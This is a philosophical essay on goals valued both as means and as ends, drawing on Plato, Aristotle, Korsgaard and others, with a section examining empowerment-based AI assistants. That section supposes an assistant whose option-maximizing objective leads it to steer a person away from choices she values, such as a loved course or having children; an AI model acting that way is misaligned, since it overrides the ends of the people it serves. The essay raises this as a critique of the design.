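# Goals That Are Both Means and Ends, and Whether a Measure of Options Can Classify Them

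## The division between gathering means and using them

Philosophers and psychologists have often divided human activity into gathering means, which people do for what it will bring, and enjoying ends, which they do for its own sake. But much of what people care about most seems to be both. For example, a 34-year-old bookkeeper is deciding whether to enrol on a three-year geology course that will use up a good part of her savings. She expects to enjoy the fieldwork and the maps. She also knows that the qualification would let her apply for jobs she cannot apply for now, and that she could go back to bookkeeping if none of them suited her. It is unclear whether her three years on the course would count as gathering means or enjoying an end.

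Both answers are plausible. An economist would probably call the course an investment, because she gives up three years' wages and gets a wider choice of work in return. A friend who has watched her collect rocks since she was nine might say that she is at last spending her money on something she loves. Both descriptions can apply to the same part of the course. She enjoys the afternoon on which she learns to read a fold in a cliff, and an employer will pay for the skill she learns then. If the lectures were useful but dull and the field trips pleasant but useless, we could count the lectures as saving and the trips as spending.

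A means is something a person wants or does because it helps to bring about something else, and an end is something she wants for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value as a means and final value as an end. (Many people call the latter "intrinsic value", but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard reserves that phrase for value that comes wholly from the thing itself.) Accumulation is gathering means, such as by putting money aside, learning a trade, or getting to know people who can help. Use is drawing down means to reach an end, as when someone pays for a concert ticket and gives up the evening to hear the music. An activity is consummatory if a person enjoys or fulfils an end in it rather than preparing for one. The instrumental–consummatory split sorts goals or acts into those that gather means and those that use them up in reaching an end. A mixed goal, such as the geology course,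 is one that a person pursues both for its own sake and for what it brings.

"Consummatory" comes from "consummate", meaning to complete, rather than from "consume", and it entered the study of behavior in that sense. In the first decade of the twentieth century, physiologists were separating an animal's final act from the reactions that lead up to it. When a monkey plucks a fruit, lifts it to its lips and eats it, each step prepares for the next until the monkey swallows. Swallowing is the consummatory act because no further effort will get the monkey anything more out of that fruit. Wallace Craig, an American psychologist who worked on pigeons and doves, built the distinction into the theory of instinct. According to the Encyclopedia.com biography *Craig, Wallace*, his most important publication was a 1918 paper that separated the appetitive behavior that begins an instinctive cycle from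 the "consummatory action" that ends it. Burghardt and Burkhardt (2018), in *Wallace Craig's Appetites and Aversions as Constituents of Instincts*, note that researchers cite the paper more now than they did in earlier decades.

For a hungry animal the sorting is plausible enough, since the cycle has a last step. Human conduct is less obliging. John Dewey, the American pragmatist philosopher, set "consummatory" beside "instrumental" in lectures of 1929 and treated the difference as one of degree. When circumstances are uncertain, he thought, people's acts become more instrumental and less consummatory, and even the acts that complete something carry a sense of what may come of them. (He also doubted that means and ends form two fixed classes.)

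The etymology matters because the split combines the question of whether a person values an act for itself with the question of whether the act leaves her with more means or fewer. To speak of gathering means and enjoying ends is to assume that preparation adds to her means and enjoyment uses them up. This is often true, as with a beach holiday, which people take for pleasure and which costs money. But completing an end need not consume anything. A pianist who plays for an hour because she loves the piece also gets better at the piano, and the bookkeeper valued the afternoon on the cliff for itself and came away from it with more means.

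### Assistance without guessing goals

The same division has turned up among AI researchers who did not set out to take a position on it. They were working on how a robot or program can help a person when it does not know what she wants. The usual method is to infer her goal from her behavior and act on that inference. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this can go wrong with a robot that operates four doors. If the person wants to go through door C and the robot infers that she wants B, its help is useless to her. A worse failure occurred in a simulation, where an assistant that was wrong about where a simulated person was heading would sometimes push a heavy block onto the square she was trying to reach. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the pair stayed stuck.

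Their alternative is to leave the goal alone and increase the person's control over her surroundings. In the door example, that means opening both B and C. Opening all four would add nothing, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C. Doors matter only for the places they lead to, so her control is measured by the number of different places she can reach.

The measure behind this idea is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. A person has a lot of empowerment when different acts now would lead to noticeably different futures. A prisoner pacing her cell has little, because an hour later it makes no difference whether she went left or right. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) uses a variant called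 effective empowerment, which is computed from how the person actually behaves rather than from the best possible behavior. An empowerment-based assistant is an AI system trained to raise empowerment, or a variant of it, without inferring what the person wants.

One working example is the coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). It learns to write the stretch of a program that a language model can easily predict and to stop where the continuation becomes hard to predict. The predictable part is boilerplate, which the programmer gains little by typing herself. If this works, the assistant stops where she has a real decision to make. The paper describes the aim as helping people "quickly reach states where they have many choices".

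Designers have two main reasons for wanting this. The first is that goals are hard to infer. Myers and colleagues point out that people may act in ways that don't serve their stated goals, or may not know what their goals are, and that a system that optimizes a slightly wrong guess can do real harm. The second is that goals change. The bookkeeper who enrols at thirty-four may by thirty-six care more about living near her mother, and an assistant that had settled on "she wants to be a geologist" would still be helping her become one. Heitzig and Potham go further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They hold that human goals are not identifiable, so they ask how many of the goals she might have a person could attain. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), had already named the ability to attain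 a wide range of possible goals as the key aspect of power. An option metric is a formula of this kind, which scores a situation by how many outcomes or goals a person could bring about from it.

Another consideration is who should do the work. Du and colleagues describe someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end, or it could clear a path and let her walk. Myers and colleagues compare the second kind of help to good parenting, which equips a child to make its own decisions without fixing the best outcome in advance. Much of the appeal of this picture is that the parent leaves those decisions to the child.

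### Where the split enters

An assistant of this kind has a reason to help with anything that opens options, so it would find the bookkeeper the application form and remind her of the deadline. It also has a reason to avoid acts that close options, or to steer her away from them. The objective that Myers and colleagues use adds up empowerment over time, so an act that reduces options today can still score well if it leads to more of them later. But later options are the only benefit that can make up for the loss. Using means to get further means therefore counts as a gain, while using them up on an end counts as a loss.

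Heitzig and Potham list "avoiding irreversible changes in the environment" among the incentives they expect their objective to give an AI system. This caution is sensible for a machine acting on its own initiative among people. But people reach many of their ends through changes they cannot undo, such as having children, scattering a father's ashes, or giving a kidney to a brother.

Myers and colleagues raise the first of these cases against their own approach. They write that perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment is that it may conflict with what the person is trying to do, especially where pursuing one goal limits her capacity to pursue others. A family that has a child has far fewer places to go on holiday, "yet we do not want assistive agents to stymie families from having children". They discuss the problem in two sentences, then turn to whose empowerment an assistant should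 raise.

A child limits more than its parents' holidays, since it also narrows where they can work and how they can spend an evening. But children also open up options. A parent can teach someone to swim, gets to know the other families at the school gate, and may have help in old age. Whether an assistant would lean for or against the child therefore depends on which futures its designers have let it distinguish, and the number of holiday destinations settles very little. The child will also have options of its own, which the measure leaves out because it assumes a single human. The example shows that the score has no term for the parents' wanting the child, so nothing in it could offset a negative balance of options, but it does not prove that an empowerment-based assistant would discourage families.

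In the bookkeeper's case, the assistant supports her plan to study geology. But if she loathed the subject and took the course only for the jobs, the assistant would have just as much reason to help her, since the course would lead to the same jobs and take the same time and money. If she loved geology but nobody was hiring geologists, she would spend three years and her savings and gain few options, so the assistant would have a reason to interest her in something else. In the original story, it gives good advice only because her job prospects, which it can register, happen to favor the same choice as her love of the subject, which it can't.

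It is hard to say yet how much this matters in practice. The systems have moved blocks around a grid, steadied a simulated lunar lander, passed ingredients in a kitchen game and completed lines of code. None of them advises anyone on courses or children. A programmer can delete a bad suggestion after accepting it, so her work uses up little permanently. The worry is about what the objective rewards, and in these settings a problem there would rarely show in the systems' behavior.

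The designers can also fairly reply that they never meant to score ends. On their view, the assistant looks after the means and the person looks after the ends, which is why it can serve people who want quite different things. Heitzig and Potham offer as a working hypothesis that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems useful as well as safe. This division of labor works well as long as means and ends are different things. The assistant can help the bookkeeper save, for example, and have no opinion about what she buys with her savings. But when a single activity is both a means and an end, the assistant cannot favor or resist it as a means and remain neutral about it as an end. It then takes a position on how she should live, which its designers wanted to avoid.

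If many human goals are both means and ends, does the split sort *goals* at all, or does it only pick out aspects that one goal can have at the same time? And what does the answer imply for a metric built on options? The mild answer is that the metric measures instrumental value correctly but omits final value, and that designers who care about final value can add a second term for it. That repair relies on separability, the assumption that one can measure a goal's final and instrumental value separately and then add them. The harsher answer is that for some mixed goals the two are not separate quantities. The geology, for instance, is useful to her partly because she loves it enough to become good at it. In such cases the metric may get instrumental value wrong as well as omitting final value.

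## Four ways a goal can be both a means and an end

Whether anyone can measure a goal's final and instrumental value separately depends on how the goal comes to have both. Philosophers noticed long ago that some goals do. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon, a companion of Socrates, wants to know why anyone should be just, and he sorts goods into three classes. We welcome some for their own sake, such as joy and harmless pleasures that bring nothing beyond the enjoyment. We love others both for themselves and for their results, such as understanding, sight and health. The rest are laborious, and we accept them only for their rewards. His examples are exercise, medical treatment, practicing medicine and making money. Socrates places justice in the second class, which he calls the "fairest".

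The bookkeeper's geology belongs there too, as a kind of understanding. Exercise is a less suitable example, since many people now run because they like it and would put it beside health. The classes sort the ways people want activities, so the same activity can fall into different classes for different people. One runner may train only for her heart, while her neighbor would run even without the health benefit.

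Glaucon also sees that it is hard to tell from outside why a person is just. A man with a reputation for justice receives honors and gifts because of it, so nobody can be sure whether he is just for justice's sake or for the rewards. Glaucon therefore imagines a just man without those rewards, who has a reputation for the greatest injustice until he dies, and asks whether he would stay just. He also imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible, which removes the penalties for wrongdoing. Speaking for people who think that nobody is just willingly, he says that no one with such a ring would refrain from taking other people's goods.

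These thought experiments require a line between a thing itself and its results, and scholars disagree about where Plato drew it. *What are the Wages of Justice?* says that the usual reading treats goods such as health as hybrids, valuable both apart from all their effects and because of them. The paper proposes instead that the value justice has "because of itself" includes its effects on the just person's own soul, such as wisdom and the greatest pleasures. Only rewards that depend on somebody's recognizing the just person count as results. There is good evidence for this in the text. Glaucon's brother asks Socrates to show what justice does for its possessor whether or not gods and humans notice it, and when Socrates turns to the wages of justice in Book X, he lists only those that come through recognition.

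The same problem arises for the bookkeeper, whose pleasure in reading a fold in a cliff could be either part of the fieldwork or a result of it. If it is a result, she wants the fieldwork as a means to pleasure, and her course is no longer a mixed goal. It seems more natural to count the pleasure as part of the fieldwork, because she could not have that pleasure without doing the fieldwork, whereas she could get the job in other ways.

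### Aristotle's degrees of finality

Aristotle ranks the classes in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He calls one end more final than another when people have less need for a further reason to pursue it. Wealth, flutes and instruments in general rank lowest, because we choose them for the sake of something else. Honor, pleasure, reason and the virtues are more final, because we choose them both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. Plato called this kind of good the fairest, but Aristotle ranks happiness above it. Happiness is final without qualification, because we always choose it for itself and never for anything further.

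For Aristotle, a thing can be useful and still be an end. He says that even if we also pursue intelligence, sight and certain pleasures and honors for the sake of something else, we would still place them among things good in themselves. His evidence that we want honor and the virtues for themselves is that "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them".

Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, takes choosing virtue "for the sake of" happiness to mean choosing it as a part of happiness, though the phrase could also mean that virtue produces happiness, as medicine produces health. In his example, a golfer both buys a putter and putts in order to play golf, but only the purchase is a preliminary, because putting is part of playing golf. Similarly, a round of golf may be part of a good holiday without causing it.

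On Ackrill's reading, we choose honor, pleasure and virtue for the sake of happiness because a happy life consists of activities that are ends in themselves. We can therefore want them both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. Happiness (*eudaimonia*) here means something closer to the best possible life than to a pleasant state of mind. Ackrill calls it "a life, not the reward of a life", and takes it to be the most final end because it includes all the others.

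Aristotle's text gives him some support. Aristotle argues that happiness is not one good among others, since if it were, adding even the smallest good would improve it. This is easiest to understand if happiness already contains the other goods. The Greek phrase usually translated as "means" can also include parts of an end. *Means and Ends* points out that the phrase denotes "things toward the end", which need not be causes of it.

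There is also a good case against him. *How Virtuous Actions are a Means to Contemplation* notes that Aristotle explains "for the sake of" only by examples in which one thing produces another: medicine aims at health, generalship at victory and building at a house. Aristotle adds that we choose honor and the virtues because we judge that by means of them we shall be happy, which sounds causal. In Book X he appears to identify complete happiness with contemplation, and it is hard to see how standing firm in battle could be a part of contemplating. The paper proposes that virtuous actions help to bring about the peace and leisure in which people can contemplate, while acting from a virtuous character remains an end in itself.

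Readers of Plato have had much the same argument. *What are the Wages of Justice?* quotes Terence Irwin, who holds that Plato ought to show that justice is a dominant component of happiness, and reports the objection that Socrates never calls it a component of happiness in the *Republic*. So the idea that one goal can be part of another may come more from modern readers than from Plato or Aristotle. Even if neither philosopher held it, some goals are parts of others, as putting is part of golf.

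A person can want a thing both for itself and for the sake of something else in at least four ways. She may have two independent reasons for an activity, as when she cycles to work because she enjoys it and because it saves her the bus fare. The activity may be part of a larger end, as putting is part of golf. She may value a thing for its own sake because it is useful, as a carpenter may treasure a plane because it cuts well. Or a thing may be useful to her only if she values it for itself, as with a friendship whose benefits would stop if she maintained it to get them.

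One activity can be a mixed goal in several of these ways at once. The bookkeeper enjoys her fieldwork and expects it to help her find a job. If she also wants to be a geologist, and not just to earn a geologist's salary, reading cliffs is part of what she wants to do.

### Three tests

She could use three tests to find out whether she wants the course for itself. In the no-results test, which Aristotle's remark about honor and virtue suggests, she considers whether she would still want the course if it led to nothing further. In the substitute test, she considers whether she would accept something else that had the same effects. In the stopping test, she considers whether she would give the course up once she had secured its effects. Aristotle comes close to stating the stopping test when he distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products apart from the activity. For example,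 a man who builds only to have a house has no reason to keep building once the house is finished.

Suppose, artificially, that the bookkeeper can put a price on everything. The three years cost her £90,000 in fees and lost wages. The enjoyment is worth £60,000 to her, spread evenly over the course, and the wider choice of jobs is worth £70,000. She enrols because the benefits total £130,000, which is more than the £90,000 cost.

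If the course led to no jobs, she would be paying £90,000 for £60,000 worth of enjoyment, so she would stay at home. The no-results test therefore makes the course look like a mere means. In the substitute test, she could swap the geology course for an online course with the same cost, skills and qualification but no cliffs and no pleasure in it. She would refuse, because she would lose £60,000 worth of enjoyment and gain nothing in return. In the stopping test, an employer gives her, after two years, all the prospects that the finished degree would have brought. She would leave, because the third year would cost her £30,000 and bring £20,000 worth of enjoyment.

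Her enjoyment was worth £60,000, but only the substitute test detected it. If the university halves the cost to £45,000, the tests agree, even though she enjoys geology no more than before. She would then take the course without any jobs at the end of it, and she would stay for a third year that cost her £15,000. The no-results test and the stopping test both compare final value with the cost of the activity, so they can miss the final value of something a person loves for itself but finds too expensive. In the substitute test the cost is the same on both sides, so the result depends on her enjoyment.

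Rewording the question helps with this. Aristotle asks whether we would still choose the thing. Richardson (1992), in *Degrees of Finality and the Highest Good in Aristotle*, paraphrases him as asking whether we would be glad to have it even if no advantage resulted. The bookkeeper would be glad of three years' fieldwork if someone gave it to her, so she passes in Richardson's wording and fails in Aristotle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm similarly came to ask what attitude would be fitting toward a thing contemplated without reference to its circumstances or consequences, and that attitude can be favorable even when the thing isn't worth what we would have to give up for it.

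The substitute test has problems too, because its result depends on the substitute. If the university offered a botany course with the same prospects, and she expected to like it even more, she would switch, although she wants geology for itself. She might also turn down the online course because she doubts that employers would respect it, in which case it does not have the same effects. The test works best when the substitute's only appeal is its effects and she is sure of getting them.

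The stopping test can mislead because some effects have to be kept up. A man who swims for his bad back has to keep swimming, so from the outside he looks the same as a man who swims because he loves the water. People also stop activities they value for their own sake. A quartet stops playing when the piece ends, but no one concludes that the players only wanted to get to the end.

Putting raises a different disagreement, because the no-results test gives opposite answers depending on whether the rest of the round counts among the results of the putt. If we take away everything that comes of a round of golf, such as the exercise, the company and the prize, a keen golfer still wants to putt. If we take away the round as well, she probably doesn't, since rolling a ball into a hole in an empty field has little appeal. G. E. Moore, an English philosopher, proposed a more drastic version of the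 test in *Principia Ethica* (1903), in which we consider what we would judge good if it existed "in absolute isolation". Moore was looking for intrinsic value, so it made sense for him to remove a thing's surroundings along with its effects. But a putt in absolute isolation is no longer part of a game, so judging it tells us very little about why a golfer cares about putting.

The substitute test gives a firmer answer here. The golfer would refuse a device that dropped the ball into the hole for her, even if it left the same number of strokes on her card. Her refusal shows that she does not regard the putt as a mere cause of something else she wants. It cannot show that she values the putt on its own, because she would also refuse if she cared about it only as part of the game.

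### Whether mixed goals are only bundles

Someone who wants to keep means and ends apart can reply that a mixed goal is only a combination of separate goals. The cyclist's trip serves a pure end, the pleasure of riding, and a pure means, getting to the office cheaply. On this view, if we describe her goals finely enough, each is either a means or an end, and "mixed" describes activities that serve a goal of each kind.

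This seems right for the cyclist, because saving the fare and enjoying the ride don't depend on each other. If her employer starts giving everyone a free bus pass, she no longer has the fare as a reason to cycle, but her enjoyment is as strong a reason as before. Richardson's description of Aristotle's middle rank of ends fits the same pattern. People would seek pleasure, virtue and reason for their own sake or for their contribution to happiness, and either reason alone would be enough.

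The bundle reply can still work when neither reason is enough on its own. At £90,000 the bookkeeper would not take the course for the enjoyment alone or for the jobs alone, but we can still describe her as having two reasons and adding them up. However, the two amounts must not depend on each other. If her job prospects depend partly on her love of geology, then taking away that love also takes away some of the £70,000, and the sum is wrong. We would need evidence to know whether the two amounts can be measured separately for real courses and jobs.

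The reply fails for a simpler reason when the goal is part of the end. A bundle has to contain a pure means, which is something that another cause could replace without any loss to the end. Buying a putter is a pure means, because the golfer could borrow one instead and lose none of her golf. Putting is part of her golf, so she cannot skip it without losing some of the end, and there is no separate means to bundle with that end. When she says that she is putting in order to play golf, she is naming the whole that the putt belongs to.

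A defender of the reply could say that the golfer's end is the satisfaction that a round produces, but this is true of some golfers at most. For them, putting is a cause of satisfaction, and a drug that produced the same feeling would do just as well. Similarly, a professional who plays only for the prize money would presumably take the money without playing. These people do not want putting as part of golf, so they are not counterexamples to the bundle reply. But a golfer who would refuse both the drug and the money wants to play, so it is wrong to describe her end as satisfaction.

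A better defense is that even if parts are not means, we can still value them one at a time. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, argues that a person's good consists of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, and that these elements are separable. He rejects the view that they must be combined to make anyone better off. If he is right, a friendship can be part of a good life and still add its own amount to the total, and removing it doesn't change the value of the other elements.

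This shows that being a part does not by itself rule out measurement. It does not bring back the bundle, though, because on Hooker's picture the friendship counts only once. Counting it as an end and again as a means to well-being would count the same value twice. Aristotle avoids the same mistake by refusing to treat happiness as one more good alongside the others. Similarly, the bookkeeper's course would look better than it is if we counted the fieldwork as something she enjoys, and then again as a step toward a life that consists partly of doing fieldwork she enjoys.

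The value of a whole is not always the sum of the values of its parts. In a round of golf, the putts are worth little to the golfer without the drives, and the drives lose much of their point if she doesn't finish the hole. How much of her pleasure comes from the putting seems to depend on the rest of the round. If Hooker is right, we may be able to add up the values of friendship and knowledge in a good life, but we can't do the same for the parts of a round of golf. It is not obvious whether we can do it for the parts of a geologist's working life.

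The whole can also govern how much of a part is worth having. *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics* observes that a person who pursues one object too ardently may lose others that are dear to him. A bundle allows for that, since separate goals compete for the same time and money. Richardson finds a closer connection in Aristotle's account of generosity. A generous person gives moderately, but she also aims at what is fine, and a moderate gift made without that aim would not be truly generous. The further end therefore helps determine what counts as doing the nearer thing well. Similarly, a golfer who loved putting so much that she stayed on the third green all afternoon would no longer be playing golf, even though she would be getting more of what the bundle reply calls her end.

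## Korsgaard on final value and intrinsic value

A keen golfer wants to sink a putt for its own sake, but only as part of a round. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1983) suggests that this can seem inconsistent because we confuse two distinctions, one about how we value a thing and the other about where its value comes from. If we confuse them, we may expect a golfer who wants the putt for itself to want it even outside a round.

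Korsgaard discusses the goodness that makes things such as friendship, books or health worth choosing, rather than the rightness of actions or the moral worth of people. Philosophers commonly divide this goodness into instrumental and intrinsic value, and use "intrinsic" for whatever we value for its own sake.

Korsgaard objects to using "intrinsic" to mean "valued for its own sake", in a passage that Pakaluk (2007) reproduces in *Distinguished Distinctions*. On her account, a thing is intrinsically good if it has its goodness in itself, and extrinsically good if it gets its goodness from some other source. Whether a person values the thing as an end or as a means is a separate question about her attitude. Sorting goods into intrinsic and instrumental mixes these two distinctions, so a good can be both or neither.

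Once we separate the two distinctions, we can ask whether they coincide. Perhaps everything worth having as an end has its value wholly in itself, but that would need an argument. Together, the two distinctions give a grid with four cells.

| | Intrinsic: the value lies wholly in the thing | Extrinsic: the value depends on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Final: good as an end** | A good will, according to Kant | Happiness, according to Kant; a mink coat, according to Korsgaard |
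| **Instrumental: good as a means** | Apparently nothing | Tools, money, chores |

Whether the bottom left cell is empty depends on what the rows describe. An anonymous commenter on Pakaluk's post observes that Korsgaard defines one distinction by how people value things and the other by what has value, and Pakaluk suspects that something has gone wrong. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, gives examples that show why this matters. A schemer may treat a person, who has intrinsic value, as a mere means to his plans. If the rows describe people's attitudes, his victim belongs in the bottom left cell, and a miser's money belongs with happiness because he values it for its own sake. But the miser is foolish to value money this way, and doing so doesn't make it good as an end.

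Langton's solution is to apply the same categories both to the ways we value things and to the ways things have value. Penicillin, for example, had instrumental value for millennia before anyone valued it. The grid above describes the value things have. On Langton's account, instrumental value is a kind of extrinsic value, because it depends on a thing's effects, and the bottom left cell is empty.

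Dale Dorsey holds that instrumental value can be intrinsic, which would fill the cell. The view has some appeal. A knife, for example, cuts because of its edge and the hardness of its steel, which belong to the knife. If its instrumental value is just its power to cut, that value seems to lie in the knife too. But in a world where nobody wanted anything cut, the knife would keep its edge, and it is hard to see what good the edge would do. It seems more natural to say that the power is intrinsic and its value extrinsic. Korsgaard doesn't need to settle this, since a filled cell would be further evidence that the two distinctions are independent. Dorsey's view is more of a problem for Langton, who holds that all instrumental value is extrinsic.

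### Things we value for themselves because they are useful

The top right cell matters most for mixed goals. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat, which Tucker quotes her discussing in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas were warmer. Someone might put a mink coat on a list of things he has always wanted, next to travel and peace of mind. The coat therefore passes the substitute test, since its owner would refuse something else with the same useful effects. But if human beings didn't feel the cold, nobody would have thought of coats. The coat's value also depends on what it costs and what it symbolizes, so Korsgaard thinks it absurd to call that value intrinsic.

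Korsgaard says much the same of handsome china and gorgeously enameled frying pans. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) quotes her as writing that people might choose such things partly for their own sakes "under the condition of their instrumentality". A cook admires the enamel for its own sake, but she would have much less reason to care about the pan if it were no good for frying.

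Suppose a plain pan is worth £30 to her and she would pay £100 for an enameled one that fries equally well. She values the enameled pan at £30 as a means and, it seems, at another £70 for its own sake. Then its base warps and it can no longer fry. If the two amounts were independent, she would have lost £30 and the pan would still be worth £70 to her. But she might like a beautiful pan much less once it can't fry, and keep it as an ornament worth £10, in which case she would have lost £90. The cyclist who gets a free bus pass is different, because she enjoys her ride as much as before.

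We can therefore call the pan's final value conditional. The pan is valuable as an end, but it has most of that value only while it works. A carpenter who treasures a plane because it cuts well values it in the same way.

Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, applies the idea to activities. A person who walks for pleasure also gets some exercise, and in her view the two are connected, because the human need for exercise is what makes walking pleasant. Similarly, people read detective stories in the evening because they need to relax, but unlike going to the dentist, they do it for pleasure. A creature that never got tired might have no use for that pleasure.

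Korsgaard's example of an architect is closer to the bookkeeper's plans. Building a house has an aim outside itself and ends when the house is finished. But an architect who loves the work looks for chances to build and starts another house as soon as she finishes one. She has made building her activity, and it can be the main end of her life. It remains a conditional end because it depends on somebody needing the houses. A career in geology would presumably be similar, since a survey loses much of its point if nobody wants the results. The bookkeeper's pleasure in rocks may be less conditional, because she was collecting them at nine, when nobody had any use for her collection.

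The idea also helps explain why Aristotle ranks ends that we never choose for the sake of anything else above ends that are also useful. Korsgaard asks why a thing should be better for being useless. She answers that Aristotle is looking for something that would make life worth living even if there were nothing to put right. A doctor heals people so that they can live well. If the only good life were a doctor's, curing everyone would leave life without a point. So although healing can be an end for the doctor, there must be some further activity that makes health worth having. On this reading, an end's usefulness is often a sign that it depends on some need or defect, but usefulness does not itself reduce the end's value.

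### Why merging the distinctions turns ends into means

The bookkeeper's fieldwork is good for her because she enjoys it, and it would do little for someone bored by rocks. Its value is therefore extrinsic, since it depends on something besides the fieldwork. If "extrinsic" meant the same as "instrumental", the fieldwork would have to be a means to something, most obviously her pleasure. Korsgaard warns that, by the same argument, music, chess and everything else that is good because somebody enjoys it would become mere means to pleasure.

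Korsgaard avoids this by separating the condition of a thing's goodness from the end it serves. Fieldwork may be worth doing only if the bookkeeper enjoys it, even though she doesn't do it for the pleasure. This is a better reason for treating the course as a mixed goal than the earlier suggestion that her pleasure is part of the fieldwork. Even if the pleasure were separate, the fieldwork could be an end whose value depended on it.

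Merging final and intrinsic value also causes a problem in the other direction. Langton describes Korsgaard's worry that if being intrinsically good just means being somebody's end, then whatever a person wants for its own sake is intrinsically good. A man who wanted his neighbor's ruin for its own sake would make it intrinsically good by wanting it. If instead only intrinsically good things are fit to be ends, goodness no longer depends on what anyone cares about.

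G. E. Moore accepted something like the latter view, though Korsgaard does not accuse him of confusing the two distinctions. He separated them and then argued that they coincide, so that the good ends are the intrinsically good things. Moore began by asking what things "ought to exist for their own sakes", as Darwall quotes him in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*. To answer this, he used his isolation test, in which we judge a thing as if nothing else existed. In *Principia Ethica*, for example, he compares a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone will ever see, and judges that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist.

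Moore's isolation test excludes any value that depends on a thing's relations to other things. In a universe without people or weather, a mink coat would just be fur sewn together. Moore would conclude that the coat is not good as an end. Korsgaard would agree that the coat would have no value there, but she would deny that a thing must keep its value in isolation to be good as an end. The test can show whether a thing's value is intrinsic, but we would need a separate argument to show that only intrinsic value can be final.

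Moore holds that goodness belongs to things independently of what people want. Korsgaard grants that this explains how a person can fail to care about something good, or take pleasure in something bad. But she objects that it makes our ability to care about good things at all seem like an accident. She thinks that most good things are good because of human needs and interests, but that wanting something makes it good only if there is sufficient reason to pursue it.

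### Kant's conditioned goods

Korsgaard finds a model for this in Kant, for whom only a good will is good without condition. He compared it to a jewel that shines by itself, and held that a good will's usefulness adds nothing to its worth. The value of all other goods depends on it. Means are good if their ends are good, ends that morality does not require are good if they contribute to happiness, and happiness is good if the happy person has a good will. So although we all want happiness for its own sake, the happiness of a contented torturer is not good.

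Happiness thus belongs in the top right cell. Health may belong there too. Eric Brown, in a comment on Pakaluk, says the Stoics thought health worth valuing as an end, though its value is not intrinsic.

Scholars disagree about why Kant makes the value of happiness depend on a good will. Langton considers three possibilities. Happiness might help a person to do her duty, she might deserve it because of her good will, or it might be good because she has chosen it. Korsgaard prefers the third, that rational choice confers value on what we choose. Langton thinks desert was Kant's main reason, and Kant does repeatedly describe virtue as worthiness to be happy. On either view, happiness is an end with extrinsic value, so the grid does not depend on which of them is right.

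Korsgaard also argues that something must be unconditionally good. When we justify a means by an end that is only conditionally good, we have to justify that end too, and the justification has to stop somewhere. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the condition of a thing's goodness need not itself be good. Cold weather, for example, is a condition of the coat's value, but there may be nothing good about the cold. If they are right, we can believe in conditional ends without accepting Kant's good will. Korsgaard later gave up the idea that value passes from people to their ends like a substance, and came to think that people confer value on themselves as well.

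### The pen and the dress

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that some final values are extrinsic, but they think that one of Korsgaard's arguments for this fails. She says that an end may be good because somebody takes an interest in it, and that its value then comes from outside it. They reply that the "source" of a thing's value could mean either the features that make it good or whatever gives those features their importance. A chess move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but those positions matter only because of human conventions. Similarly, the bookkeeper's interest might give geology its value for her, while she values it entirely for its own features. Its value would then still be intrinsic in their sense.

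A clear case of extrinsic final value would be something that people value for itself partly because of its relations to other things. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers value it because it was hers, and an identical dress from the same shop would not do. Perhaps they want the dress only as a means to feeling connected with her. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that people who idolize Diana do not simply find the dress useful for some purpose, and compare it to an untouched wilderness, which we might value even if we could never visit it.

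Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. In a passage Tucker quotes, Kagan says that the pen stopped being useful long ago, yet the world would be worse if someone destroyed it. He suggests that most or all of its final value is due to what Lincoln did with it. Unlike the frying pan, which would lose most of its final value if it stopped working, the pen would keep its final value even if it ran out of ink.

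One objection to these examples is that the valuable thing is the state of affairs that a dress which belonged to Diana exists, rather than the dress itself. Her ownership is part of that state, so the state's value is intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards, since if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They add that people respond to valuable things in many ways besides bringing about states of affairs, such as cherishing a dress or protecting a wilderness.

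### Whether the examples survive

Tucker believes that none of the three famous examples has final value. He finds three accounts of final value in the work of "conditionalists", his name for people who think a thing's final value can depend on its relations. On the first account, a thing has final value only if it does not get its value from the value of something else. On the second, it must be fitting to care about the thing for its own sake. On the third, the thing must add directly to the value of the world. He argues that each account rules out the conditionalists' own examples.

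Tucker argues that if the pen has final value, this is because it was useful, and it was useful because what it helped to bring about was good. The pen therefore has its value because something else has value, so it fails the condition about where value comes from. Tucker argues similarly about the other two accounts. The coat fails the condition because its value depends on the value of keeping warm. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that the dress is valuable just because Diana owned it, but Tucker replies that it would not have the same value if she had been a villain, so its value depends on the value of her life.

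A conditionalist could say that final value may come partly, but not wholly, from the value of something else. Tucker thinks this is too broad. A knife's instrumental value depends partly on its shape, so on this view the knife would have final value simply because it cuts well.

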